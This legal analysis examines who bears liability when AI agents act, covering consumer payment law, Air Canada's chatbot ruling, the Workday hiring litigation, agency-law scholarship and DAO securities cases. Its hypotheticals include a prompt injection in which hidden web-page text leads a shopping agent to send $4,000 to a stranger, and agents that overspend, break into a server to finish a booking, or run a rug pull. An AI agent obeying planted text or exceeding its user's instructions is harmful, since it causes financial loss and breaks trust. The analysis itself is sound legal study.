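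The official comment is easier to defend when the other person is a co-worker, because the consumer chose him, knows him and can demand the extra $3,960 from him, which she cannot do with software. Her claim against the provider depends on their contract and on general legal principles, and Goodwin considers such disputes unresolved. The outcome would depend on what she told the agent, how it interpreted her instruction and what records exist. If the provider's terms validly exclude its liability, there is a responsibility gap, because a human assistant would have owed her the money.

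### When a stranger takes control

The consumer is better protected if a stranger hacks the provider, copies her card number and spends $4,000. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* describe a very similar case, in which a fraudster steals a consumer's account details from the computers of a merchant or lender she shared them with. The transfer is unauthorized because she furnished her details to the company, not to the thief. She would owe no more than $50 if she reported the theft within two business days of learning of it. The bank could not charge her more for choosing the app carelessly.

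Prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose the stranger plants hidden text on a web page, and the agent reads it and sends him $4,000. He has never seen the card number, and the provider still holds it with the woman's permission. She could argue that the stranger initiated the transfer through the agent. The CFPB also gives the example of an unauthorized transfer in which a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and makes a payment from its mobile wallet.

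The bank could answer that the provider initiated the transfer, which would bring back the exclusion. Or it could argue that the woman initiated it herself through her tool, which would make her like someone persuaded by a fraudster to send him money. Banks generally treat such payments as authorized. Treating deception of the agent as deception of its user helped the shop owner in his dispute with a dishonest wholesaler, but here it would leave the user with the loss. The comparison with the hacked wallet seems better, because in both cases the stranger chose the recipient and the amount.

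### Whether the transfer was "incorrect"

Banks must also correct an "incorrect" transfer, a separate category of error that does not require an unauthorized person. A court is more likely to compare the transfer with the instruction the bank received than with what the consumer wanted. Under that test the woman loses, because the bank paid exactly what the seller charged to the card, even though paying $4,000 on a $40 errand is incorrect in the everyday sense. If a transfer were incorrect whenever it differed from what the consumer wanted, a co-worker who withdrew too much would also have made an incorrect transfer, and the comment that makes the consumer fully liable for that withdrawal would have little effect.

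Reporting an error may still help her, because the bank must investigate promptly and reasonably. In 2019 the CFPB found that an institution had failed to do so when it summarily rejected disputes from customers who had previously bought from the same merchant. A bank that rejected every dispute involving an AI agent could face the same objection.

The category may be more useful against the provider. Under Regulation E, a "financial institution" includes a company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers, as some payment apps do. A provider that gives the woman a digital wallet for her agent might qualify, and would then have its own duty to correct errors. Unlike her bank, it received the instruction to spend $40, so its $4,000 transfer would be incorrect even on the narrow reading. A provider that only types her card number into the seller's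 checkout page probably issues no access device and has no duty to correct errors.

The argument also works against a bank that supplies the agent. Under the CFPB's official comments, consumers are not liable for erroneous transfers initiated by a bank's employee. It would be odd if the bank could shift that loss to consumers by replacing the employee with software.

### The same purchase on a credit card

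The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which implements it, limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. But authority has a wider meaning under these rules than under Regulation E. A payment is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and apparent authority depends on what the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe. Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the woman would probably fail again if she claimed the $4,000 purchase was unauthorized.

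The bank's argument is weaker if the seller's website received only a card number and a delivery address, because the seller may have assumed that the woman herself was ordering and so formed no belief about an agent's authority. A court could still find that she made the purchase look genuine by giving the agent her card, or it could treat the agent as her tool and attribute the purchase to her directly. If a stranger stole the card number from the provider, he would normally have no authority of any kind, and the $50 limit would apply.

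Her better option is to dispute the purchase itself. Regulation Z lets consumers dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The seller delivered what the agent ordered, so the second ground does not fit well, but she can refuse the toasters and rely on the first. This is harder with an airline ticket. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight with only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets all the traveller's instructions, but she may not be able to use it.

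If the dispute succeeds, the card issuer credits her account, but in practice the merchant bears the loss, even if it filled the order correctly. Large merchants can use their contracts with agent providers to pass the loss on. Smaller ones often lack the bargaining power to do this, and payment processors may penalize or drop them if they lose too many disputes.

### What banks and regulators want

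Some banks are trying to settle the matter by contract. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had changed their terms by late November 2026. Citibank's new terms treat everything an outside company's agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent.

In its summary *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), Wells Fargo told customers that it "may" treat an AI tool's requests as if the customer had made them directly. The agreement itself is firmer, as quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026): an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you".

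This is a deeming rule written by one of the parties. If it were fully effective, no transfer by an agent could count as an unauthorized transfer, because the customer would always be treated as having initiated it. But the Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, and the CFPB considers a contract containing such a waiver to violate the Act.

The new terms may change little when an agent exceeds its instructions, since the regulation probably puts that loss on the customer already. They matter more when a thief steals the customer's details from the provider. The CFPB treats the thief's transfers as unauthorized, so a term that makes the customer pay for them is probably unenforceable, though it could still discourage her from reporting the theft. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators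 are examining whether the banks' liability terms are unfair.

Banks are understandably concerned that their own records show the payment but not the instruction, so they can't tell whether the woman asked for one toaster or 100. Some large banks have begun detecting and removing outside agents in customer accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new legislation is unlikely soon and may be unnecessary, and suggests private rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks. The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America attended the symposium behind the association's white paper, but the event's rules kept most remarks anonymous.

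A New York enforcement attorney argued instead at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). There is a good case for this, because the provider received the instruction and could have stopped the agent from spending more than $40. But calling the provider a "person" under Regulation E would not shift the loss to it as long as the exclusion for furnished access devices applies. Regulators would have to narrow the exclusion for commercial agents or make providers liable directly. The association reported in January 2026 that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by AI agents. In June, New York's financial regulator said it was working out how existing consumer protections should apply (Ashurst Perkins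 Coie, *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*).

### Card-network rules

The card networks are writing their own rules. Visa released a framework for payments by agents on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to Goodwin, a provider must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, apply matching spending controls and keep records. A provider that followed these rules would have blocked the $4,000 payment if the woman had set a $40 limit in the app. An instruction in ordinary language, such as "buy a cheap toaster", is harder to turn into a spending control.

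If the controls fail, the cardholder may get little help from the network. According to TinyFish's *Who Pays to Unwind It*, Visa's rules hold cardholders responsible for what their agents do, and the standard reasons for disputing a payment do not include an agent's misunderstanding. The major networks promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorized transactions, which is more generous than federal law, but that promise does not cover the woman if her agent's purchase counts as authorized. She can still sue the provider for breach of contract, and the records Visa requires could help her prove what she asked for.

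These rules apply only to payments over the card networks. Some technology and cryptocurrency companies are building cheaper payment systems for agents, and the Consumer Bankers Association warns that these may lack the same protections. An agent told to find the lowest price could choose one of these systems, and the customer might not discover that she lacked those protections until she tried to dispute the payment.

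## Who is the agent: Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's hiring software

When a bank's terms treat an AI agent's payments as the customer's own, the bank is doing by contract what agency law does for human representatives. Lawyers naturally turn to agency law when software acts, but the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires both the principal and the agent to be persons.

The Restatement's commentary also treats a computer program as an instrumentality of the person who uses it, and an unexpected malfunction does not turn the program into an agent. On this view, a shop's AI agent is a tool of the shop, like its till or fax machine. The commentary dates from 2006 and qualifies its statement about programs with the words "at present", so a court could treat that statement as out of date without rejecting the rest of the Restatement.

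### What is lost if software is only an instrument

The instrument view works well when the software does roughly what its user wanted, because the act is then the user's own, but less well when the software goes wrong. Agency law has rules for representatives who go wrong, but those rules assume that someone other than the principal acted.

One of these rules is apparent authority, which can bind a shop to a discount that its salesman had no permission to give. The rule applies only if the customer reasonably believed that the salesman had permission, and nobody could reasonably believe that a salesman may sell a car for a dollar. If a chatbot makes the offer and the court treats the chatbot as only an instrument, the court must ask whether the shop itself made the offer. It must also look elsewhere for a limit, usually in the law of mistake.

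Agents also owe a duty of loyalty. A human buyer who secretly took a commission from the wholesaler would have to hand it over to the shop owner. Software cannot owe a duty or hand over money. The developer may have taken the commission, but it normally deals with the owner under a contract it wrote.

The third loss concerns strangers harmed by a program. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer must pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised the employee carefully. The doctrine does not cover a program, which cannot commit a wrong because it owes nobody a legal duty. The injured person must usually prove instead that the business itself was careless or that the product was defective. The American rules on electronic agents do not help, because they deal with contracts and other transactions between willing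 parties.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a business's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out claims made after travel.

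Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about C$1,640, and applied for the refund on 17 November. An Air Canada employee later pointed to the link and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund, so Moffatt brought a claim for C$880 without a lawyer.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission", though the description of the chatbot as a separate entity was his, not the airline's. The airline's actual argument was arguably stranger, because a company is ordinarily responsible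 for what its human representatives tell customers too.

Rivers did not use agency law. He treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- What it told Moffatt was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It had been negligent in saying so.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the information.
- The reliance caused a loss.

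He found all five. He wrote that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and that it made no difference whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot conversation. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The outcome is hard to fault, but the reasoning might not make every company liable for its chatbot's errors. The claim Rivers upheld depended on a lack of reasonable care, although he also wrote that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, which sounds like liability regardless of fault. He inferred carelessness mainly from the inaccurate answer and from the airline's failure to explain why its web page deserved more trust than its chatbot. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. A company that could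 prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defeat the same claim.

Apparent authority would be a stricter basis for liability. If a ticket clerk had promised the refund, and clerks normally explain refunds, the airline could have been bound however well it had trained him. A court could reach the same result for a chatbot by treating its answer as the airline's own contractual promise. Rivers did not do this, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the answer, while someone who asks an AI agent by telephone may have no record to show a tribunal.

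### Mobley v. Workday and "any agent"

Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website and was the only company in the case. Employers who screen job applicants with software usually buy it from another company, and Derek Mobley sued the seller, Workday, a California company whose systems many large employers use to receive and sort applications. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard similar to the one he already had there as a contractor.

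Mobley sued under four federal statutes: the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which he used only to claim intentional race discrimination; Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act; and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The last three restrict employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. In January 2024 the court agreed that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency, and he amended his complaint to add the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, according to Proskauer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief in his support, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

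Title VII and the age and disability statutes define an employer as a person with at least 15 employees (20 under the age statute) and "any agent" of such a person. Workday argued that these words make employers liable for what their agents do, without making the agents liable themselves. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late and that the argument was wrong in any case. The statutes forbid employers to discriminate and define employers to include agents, so an agent that discriminates is itself breaking the law.

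Lin had to address *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents of their employer. She thought the court's two reasons did not extend to Workday. The first was that Congress had exempted small businesses, so it could hardly have meant to bankrupt individual employees, but Workday is not an individual with limited means. The second was that suing an employer is enough to make it control its own supervisors, but Workday's customers allegedly did not have such tight control over Workday or its tools.

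At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical software company that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who do not know it does this. The lawyer accepted that anyone suing an employer for intentional discrimination would have to show that it knew. It seemed to Lin that, on Workday's reading, nobody would then be liable for intentional discrimination. She called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". It is also a responsibility gap, since a human recruitment contractor who did the same thing could be liable under the decisions she cited.

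### The company as agent and the software as its means

Lin concluded that the agent was Workday, which is a corporation and therefore a person. Its customers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others, and it used software to do that job. Lin wrote in places about delegating work to "an automated agent", but she did not make software an agent at law, and she had no need to decide the software's legal status.

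Lin relied on *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association* (1982), in which an outside administrator calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held the administrator liable under Title VII because the employer had delegated employee benefits to it, and did not ask how the administrator had done its calculations. Lin thought it would be absurd if the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that produced the same figures.

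Under her reading, most software companies are not agents of the employers who use their products. If an employer sorts applicants by birthday in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of the company whose email service carries the rejections.

The agent is harder to identify when the tool is a general-purpose AI model. If an employer pastes 500 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best 20, the chatbot takes part in the decision much as Workday's tools allegedly did. But its developer never offered to screen applicants for this employer and may forbid such use in its terms. Legal agency requires the agent's consent, so the developer looks more like the maker of the spreadsheet. The employer could still be liable for the result. A start-up that built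 a recruitment product on the same model would be a more natural agent than the model's developer.

The ruling is also a slightly awkward fit with the common law of agency. Under the Restatement, an agent acts subject to the principal's control, yet Lin treated the customers' lack of tight control as a reason to hold Workday liable. The two can be reconciled because a principal needs the right to give instructions but need not supervise every act, and employers can apparently switch Workday's features on and off. But as an AI system works more independently, its supplier looks less like a conventional agent, and a court must rely more on the broad purpose of the discrimination statutes to hold the supplier liable. That makes *Mobley* a weaker precedent for ordinary contract or injury claims.

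Her order left in place any mental element the law requires. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged only that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, not that it intended them. His disparate impact claims survived. Such claims challenge a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group, regardless of intent. The distinction affects what plaintiffs can recover, because Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Black applicants can claim those damages if a human screener deliberately rejects them because of their race, but not if software learns to do the same without anyone at the vendor or the employer intending it.

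### From one applicant to a possible class of millions

On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which people must choose to join. Workday objected that nobody could belong to the group because the company "does not offer" employment recommendations. Lin rejected this in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), citing Workday's own statements. Its website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and it had told Mobley's lawyers that one tool, Candidate Skills Match, rates how well an applicant's skills match a job as strong, good, fair or low. Lin reasoned that the software could take part in the decision even if, as Workday maintained, it could not reject anyone without some human involvement. Workday also warned that the group might run to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied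 that widespread discrimination, if proved, was no reason to keep the applicants from hearing about the case.

The 2026 rulings mostly concerned who may sue and under which law. HR Dive reported that in March Lin held that the age statute protects job applicants as well as employees, but dismissed some claims under Californian law with permission to try again. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summarized the order as "not much, carry on". Workday then asked to appeal the question about applicants immediately to the Ninth Circuit. According to a July entry on Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page, Lin refused because an appeal at that stage would not speed up the case.

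Her ruling of 22 June mattered more for accountability. The plaintiffs had repaired their claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act by alleging that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin rejected this argument, citing *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision. An agent of this kind is directly liable for the regulated activities it carries out on the employer's behalf. A vendor therefore cannot defend itself in California by showing that each employer acted innocently.

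No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Lin to refuse class actions for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people in the collective. It also argues that a court could decide only job by job whether Workday was an agent, because recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. By Workday's own count, more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

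Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The comparison may weaken the claim that the AI caused the rejections, but it is fairly crude, since most applications for most jobs fail with or without software. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

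If Workday wins, it could still legally count as an agent, but each applicant may have to find out which employer used which feature and then sue over a single job, which few people could afford. The EEOC is unlikely to sue on their behalf. Seyfarth Shaw found that the agency had brought no case of its own over AI in the workplace even before Executive Order 14281, which in 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

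### Whether agency law suits AI agents

*Moffatt* and *Mobley* both held a company to account without treating software as an agent. Legal scholars disagree about whether agency law can do more than this.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) uses ideas about human agents from law and economics mainly to diagnose problems with AI agents. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. That instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, when it must report back or ask permission, and whether it may pass work to other agents, human or artificial. Lawyers and economists have long studied such questions for human agents, who usually have information their principals lack, work from instructions that never cover everything, and may have interests that diverge from their principals'.

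The usual remedies are to pay the agent well, monitor him and punish him if he cheats. Kolt doubts that these will work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale nobody can follow. He argues instead for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and to assign liability for them. One objection is that he focuses on conflicts between the user and the software, which cannot profit at the user's expense. Any conflict of interest is likely to be between the user and the company that built or runs the agent, and consumer law can regulate that relationship without a theory of agency. Kolt's approach still helps identify what a contract with that company should cover.

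In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), law professor Desai and computer scientist Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents. They argue that AI agents are "fundamentally software", which engineers can constrain in ways that no employer can constrain a person. They would use agency law to identify harms and computer science to avoid them. They rely largely on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed channels through which one program requests actions from another. If a wholesaler's API rejects any order above 500 units, an AI agent that uses it cannot order 1,000, no matter what it has misunderstood. They also worry that the language of agency helps people who want to present software as a mind.

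Many agents do not go through such channels. Kolt describes Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025 that types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser much as a human would. A wholesaler can put limits on its web page too, but it has to anticipate the need for them, and a limit that suits human customers may not suit software. Even with better engineering, a court still has to decide who pays when a control fails, and Desai and Riedl's list of harms is not enough on its own to settle that.

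They do find one thing in agency law that computer science lacks, the fiduciary duty of loyalty. They would have developers train it into their models as part of value alignment, the work of making a model behave as people want. This is sensible, but a user cannot sue a model for disloyalty, so somebody with assets has to owe the duty as well.

Lee's term for developers, "shadow principals", suggests who that might be. The developer trains an AI agent, chooses its defaults and writes standing instructions that the user, who appears to be in charge, may never see. The tenant whose agent signed a two-year lease may therefore have shared control of the agent with a company she had never thought about. But a principal in law acquires rights under a contract as well as liabilities. If the developer were a true principal, the landlord might demand the rent from it and the developer might claim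 the apartment, which neither side wanted. The label is more convincing as a reason to hold developers responsible for the influence they keep than as a description of who is party to the contract.

Other scholars, several of whom Kolt cites, focus on harm to strangers and would apply the employer's liability by analogy. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposes that a corporation should answer for an algorithm as it would for an employee if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. Otherwise, a company could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would have courts judge AI systems by objective standards of conduct, because the systems have no intentions, and hold the people and companies that use them responsible.

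This would fill the largest gap left by the Restatement, and it does not require software to be a person. But the limit on employer liability is hard to apply to AI agents. A delivery company pays if its driver hits a cyclist on his round, but usually not if he has abandoned the round to settle a private quarrel. Courts draw that line partly by asking whether the employee meant to serve the employer. An AI agent that breaks into a server to finish a booking has no private life separate from its work. A court could treat everything the agent does as part of the job, which would make its user's liability wider than an employer's. Or it could ask whether the act was a foreseeable result of the task, which would reopen the dispute over foreseeability that divided the Singaporean working group.

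Two companies can also meet Diamantis's test at once. Workday controls its software and profits from it, and so does an employer that switches on the features and saves the cost of a recruiter. The California ruling allows both to be liable for discrimination. In other areas of law, judges or legislators would have to decide whether the victim may collect full damages from either company, and how the two should split them.

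### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed writing part of agency law into statute. His AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would place duties of loyalty on companies that provide AI agents. The bill avoids the problem of personhood as *Mobley* does, by putting the duty on a company and treating the software as the company's means of carrying it out. It also addresses the complaint that a user cannot sue a model for disloyalty.

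A duty of loyalty would matter most where a provider earns money from the other side. If an agent steered the tenant towards a landlord who paid its provider a commission, she would have grounds for complaint whatever the provider's terms said. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act addresses the same conflict of interest through disclosure and the consumer's confirmation. A duty of loyalty can go further, because a provider may disclose a commission in small print and still favour the landlord.

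The bill leaves open who pays for an honest error. An agent that reads 100 as 1,000 may leave a shop owner with ten times too much stock, even though the agent was not disloyal and its provider gains nothing. Agency law handles such mistakes by humans through a separate duty of care, which requires a careless agent to compensate the principal. Loyalty to the user also does not protect the people on the other side of the transaction, who may suffer because the agent pursued its user's interests too hard.

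Some errors will also be hard to tell from disloyalty. Suppose the provider earns a 2% commission on every purchase and its agent orders 1,000 units instead of 100. The owner could argue that the commission gave the provider little reason to build a check on large orders. He would still have to show that the commission, and not a misread number, caused the agent to order the extra 900 units, and the provider would hold most of the evidence.

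## Securities and commodities law: Ooki DAO and Uniswap

A duty of loyalty helps only if someone can identify the company that owes it. In cryptocurrency markets, developers have built trading systems that no company admits to running, and American courts have had to decide who is liable for them under the securities and commodities laws. Most of these systems contain no AI, but their defenders argued that there was only software and nobody to sue. Users of AI agents may well make the same argument.

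The software consists of smart contracts, which are computer programs and not necessarily legal contracts. A developer stores the program on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many independent computers, and the program runs whenever a user sends it money or an instruction. Anyone who holds a smart contract's administrator keys can change or pause it. A contract that nobody can change is called immutable, and it keeps running as written. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that governs such software by voting. Its members hold tokens, which are usually tradable, and members with more tokens have more votes.

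The statutes define "person" broadly enough to cover informal groups. The Securities Act of 1933 includes associations, partnerships and "any unincorporated organization". The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers natural persons, companies and governments, and defines "company" to include any organised group of persons. The Commodity Exchange Act lists "individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations, and trusts". None of the three definitions mentions software, but their breadth means that a DAO can be a person without registering anywhere, provided that there are people in it.

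### The case against Ooki DAO

From 2019, the company bZeroX ran a platform on which anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet could put up collateral and make leveraged bets on the prices of virtual currencies. The company held keys that let it update the code, suspend trading and direct users' funds, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). In August 2021, bZeroX transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, which ran the platform in the same way and kept collecting fees. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates U.S. futures markets, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the platform beyond the reach of American law.

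In September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO. The DAO had no postal address, so Judge William Orrick let the agency serve the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and a notice in its online forum. Four outside parties, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected. They argued, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), that the DAO was a technology and that suing it made as much sense as suing "the internet".

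Orrick rejected this because token holders now controlled the platform through the same keys that bZeroX had used, as Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC’s Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) explains. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for what it did with the keys, so it could sue the organisation that took them over.

He also found that the DAO met California's test for an unincorporated association. The test requires at least two members who have agreed to pursue a "common lawful purpose" and who act under a shared name, in circumstances where fairness requires treating them as an entity. The DAO was accused of running an illegal exchange, which seems at odds with a "lawful" purpose, but the test would be of little use if a group could escape it by breaking the law.

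The judge was somewhat cautious about service through the chat box. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023), he accepted that the DAO knew of the lawsuit but told the CFTC to serve at least one token holder too. *CFTC Must Serve Ooki DAO Founders After Chat Box Uproar* (Jarvis, 2022) reported that this meant serving the founders. A week later, the judge confirmed that the online notice had been enough, partly because members had discussed the case on the DAO's own channels.

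Nobody appeared for Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggested a reason, that anyone who defended it would have identified himself as a member and might have become personally liable. In June 2023 Orrick gave judgment by default. The Commodity Exchange Act makes "any person" liable, and he held that the DAO was a person because it was an association under either the state or the federal definition. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, which is $214,514 for each of three violations:

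- It dealt in leveraged commodity transactions off a registered exchange.
- It acted as a futures broker without registering.
- It did not check its customers' identities or guard against money laundering.

He also ordered the website taken down, since this might be the only way to give his ban on further violations any effect.

A default judgment is weak authority, because the judge takes the agency's factual allegations as true. This one deserves a little more weight than most, since the four objectors had argued the legal question fully. In a separate order, the CFTC (2023) found the founders liable, as members of the DAO, for debts arising from its violations, which ensured that someone could be made to pay.

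Orrick's reasoning would easily apply to a DAO that put an AI agent in charge of its platform. If the token holders could vote to replace the agent, they would still have the kind of control over the platform that mattered to him.

### When investors in a DAO may be partners

An association can be liable and still have little money, so claimants look for members who have more. In spring 2023, Andrew Samuels bought about 132 tokens issued by Lido DAO, and he sold them at a loss that June. He sued, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. Lido pools customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and stakes it, putting it up as collateral for the right to verify transactions and earn rewards. Samuels alleged that Lido had more than $30 billion staked at once and over 70 employees. One of its three founders lived in Cyprus, another in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands and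 the third in an unknown place.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a company called Dolphin argued on Lido's behalf that Lido was autonomous software, which cannot be sued. It added that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity. Judge Vince Chhabria called this circular. He reasoned that software does not hire 70 people or keep a treasury, and that Samuels was suing the organisation that operated the software, not the software.

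Judge Chhabria then considered whether Lido was a general partnership. In California, two or more persons form one when they carry on a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Each partner is liable for the partnership's debts. Three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, had bought large stakes and had taken part in running Lido or announced that they would. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million. Chhabria held that Samuels had adequately alleged that all three were partners. He dismissed the claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged too little about what it did.

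The court ruled on allegations, so the evidence could still show a narrower partnership, perhaps only the founders, or a wider one that includes everyone who ever voted. The wider version would be harsh on someone with 132 tokens, and harsher if her AI agent had bought them and cast the votes. The agent could not be a partner, because a partnership consists of persons, so only the user could be. She could argue that she had never taken part in the business, and she would probably avoid liability as a partner under Samuels's theory, which limits the partnership to those able to participate meaningfully.

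### Uniswap and the anonymous sellers

Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz were also defendants in a New York case about Uniswap, an exchange run by smart contracts, and they won. The main difference from the Lido case is that Uniswap's users lost money on tokens created by third parties, while Samuels bought tokens that Lido itself had issued.

On Uniswap, people trade with a pool of two tokens instead of with each other. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc.* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York gives the formula for these trades as *x* × *y* = *k*, where *x* and *y* are the quantities of the two tokens and *k* stays constant during a trade. If an issuer opens a pool with 10 ether and 1,000,000 units of a new token, *k* is 10,000,000. A buyer who puts in 1 ether raises the pool's ether to 11. The pool must then hold about 909,091 of the new tokens, so the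 buyer receives about 90,909, ignoring the 0.3% fee. In a "rug pull", the issuer then withdraws everything in the pool, including the 11 ether, and the buyer has no pool in which to sell the new tokens.

Six people who had lost money on dozens of such tokens could not find the issuers, who had traded anonymously. As Judge Katherine Polk Failla put it, they had "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant". They sued the company that developed Uniswap, its chief executive, a related foundation and three investment firms.

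Their first claim was that the defendants had sold unregistered securities. Intent is irrelevant to that claim, but under *Pinter v. Dahl*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a seller must be either the owner who passes title to the buyer or someone who successfully solicits the purchase for his own financial benefit or the owner's. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc.* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the developers were neither. Title stayed with the issuers and others who had supplied tokens to the pools. Even if title passed briefly through the software, the developers were too remote from the sale. Social media posts calling the platform safe did not solicit anyone to buy a particular token.

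The users also asked to cancel their trades, arguing that the smart contracts were unlawful contracts with the developers. Both courts thought it "defies logic" to hold the author of code liable on this basis for a third party's misuse of it. The code could be used lawfully, for example to exchange ether for bitcoin, and the fraud came from how the issuers used it.

In the passage most useful for thinking about AI agents, the users compared the developers to a company whose self-driving cars injure people because of a flaw. Failla preferred the defendants' comparison to a self-driving car that someone else uses to rob a bank. That comparison is convincing for Uniswap, because the code priced and settled trades as its developers intended and a human chose to steal. It would be much less convincing if an AI agent had created the token, promoted it and emptied the pool because it had been told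 to make money. The users' comparison would then be closer, because no human would have chosen to steal.

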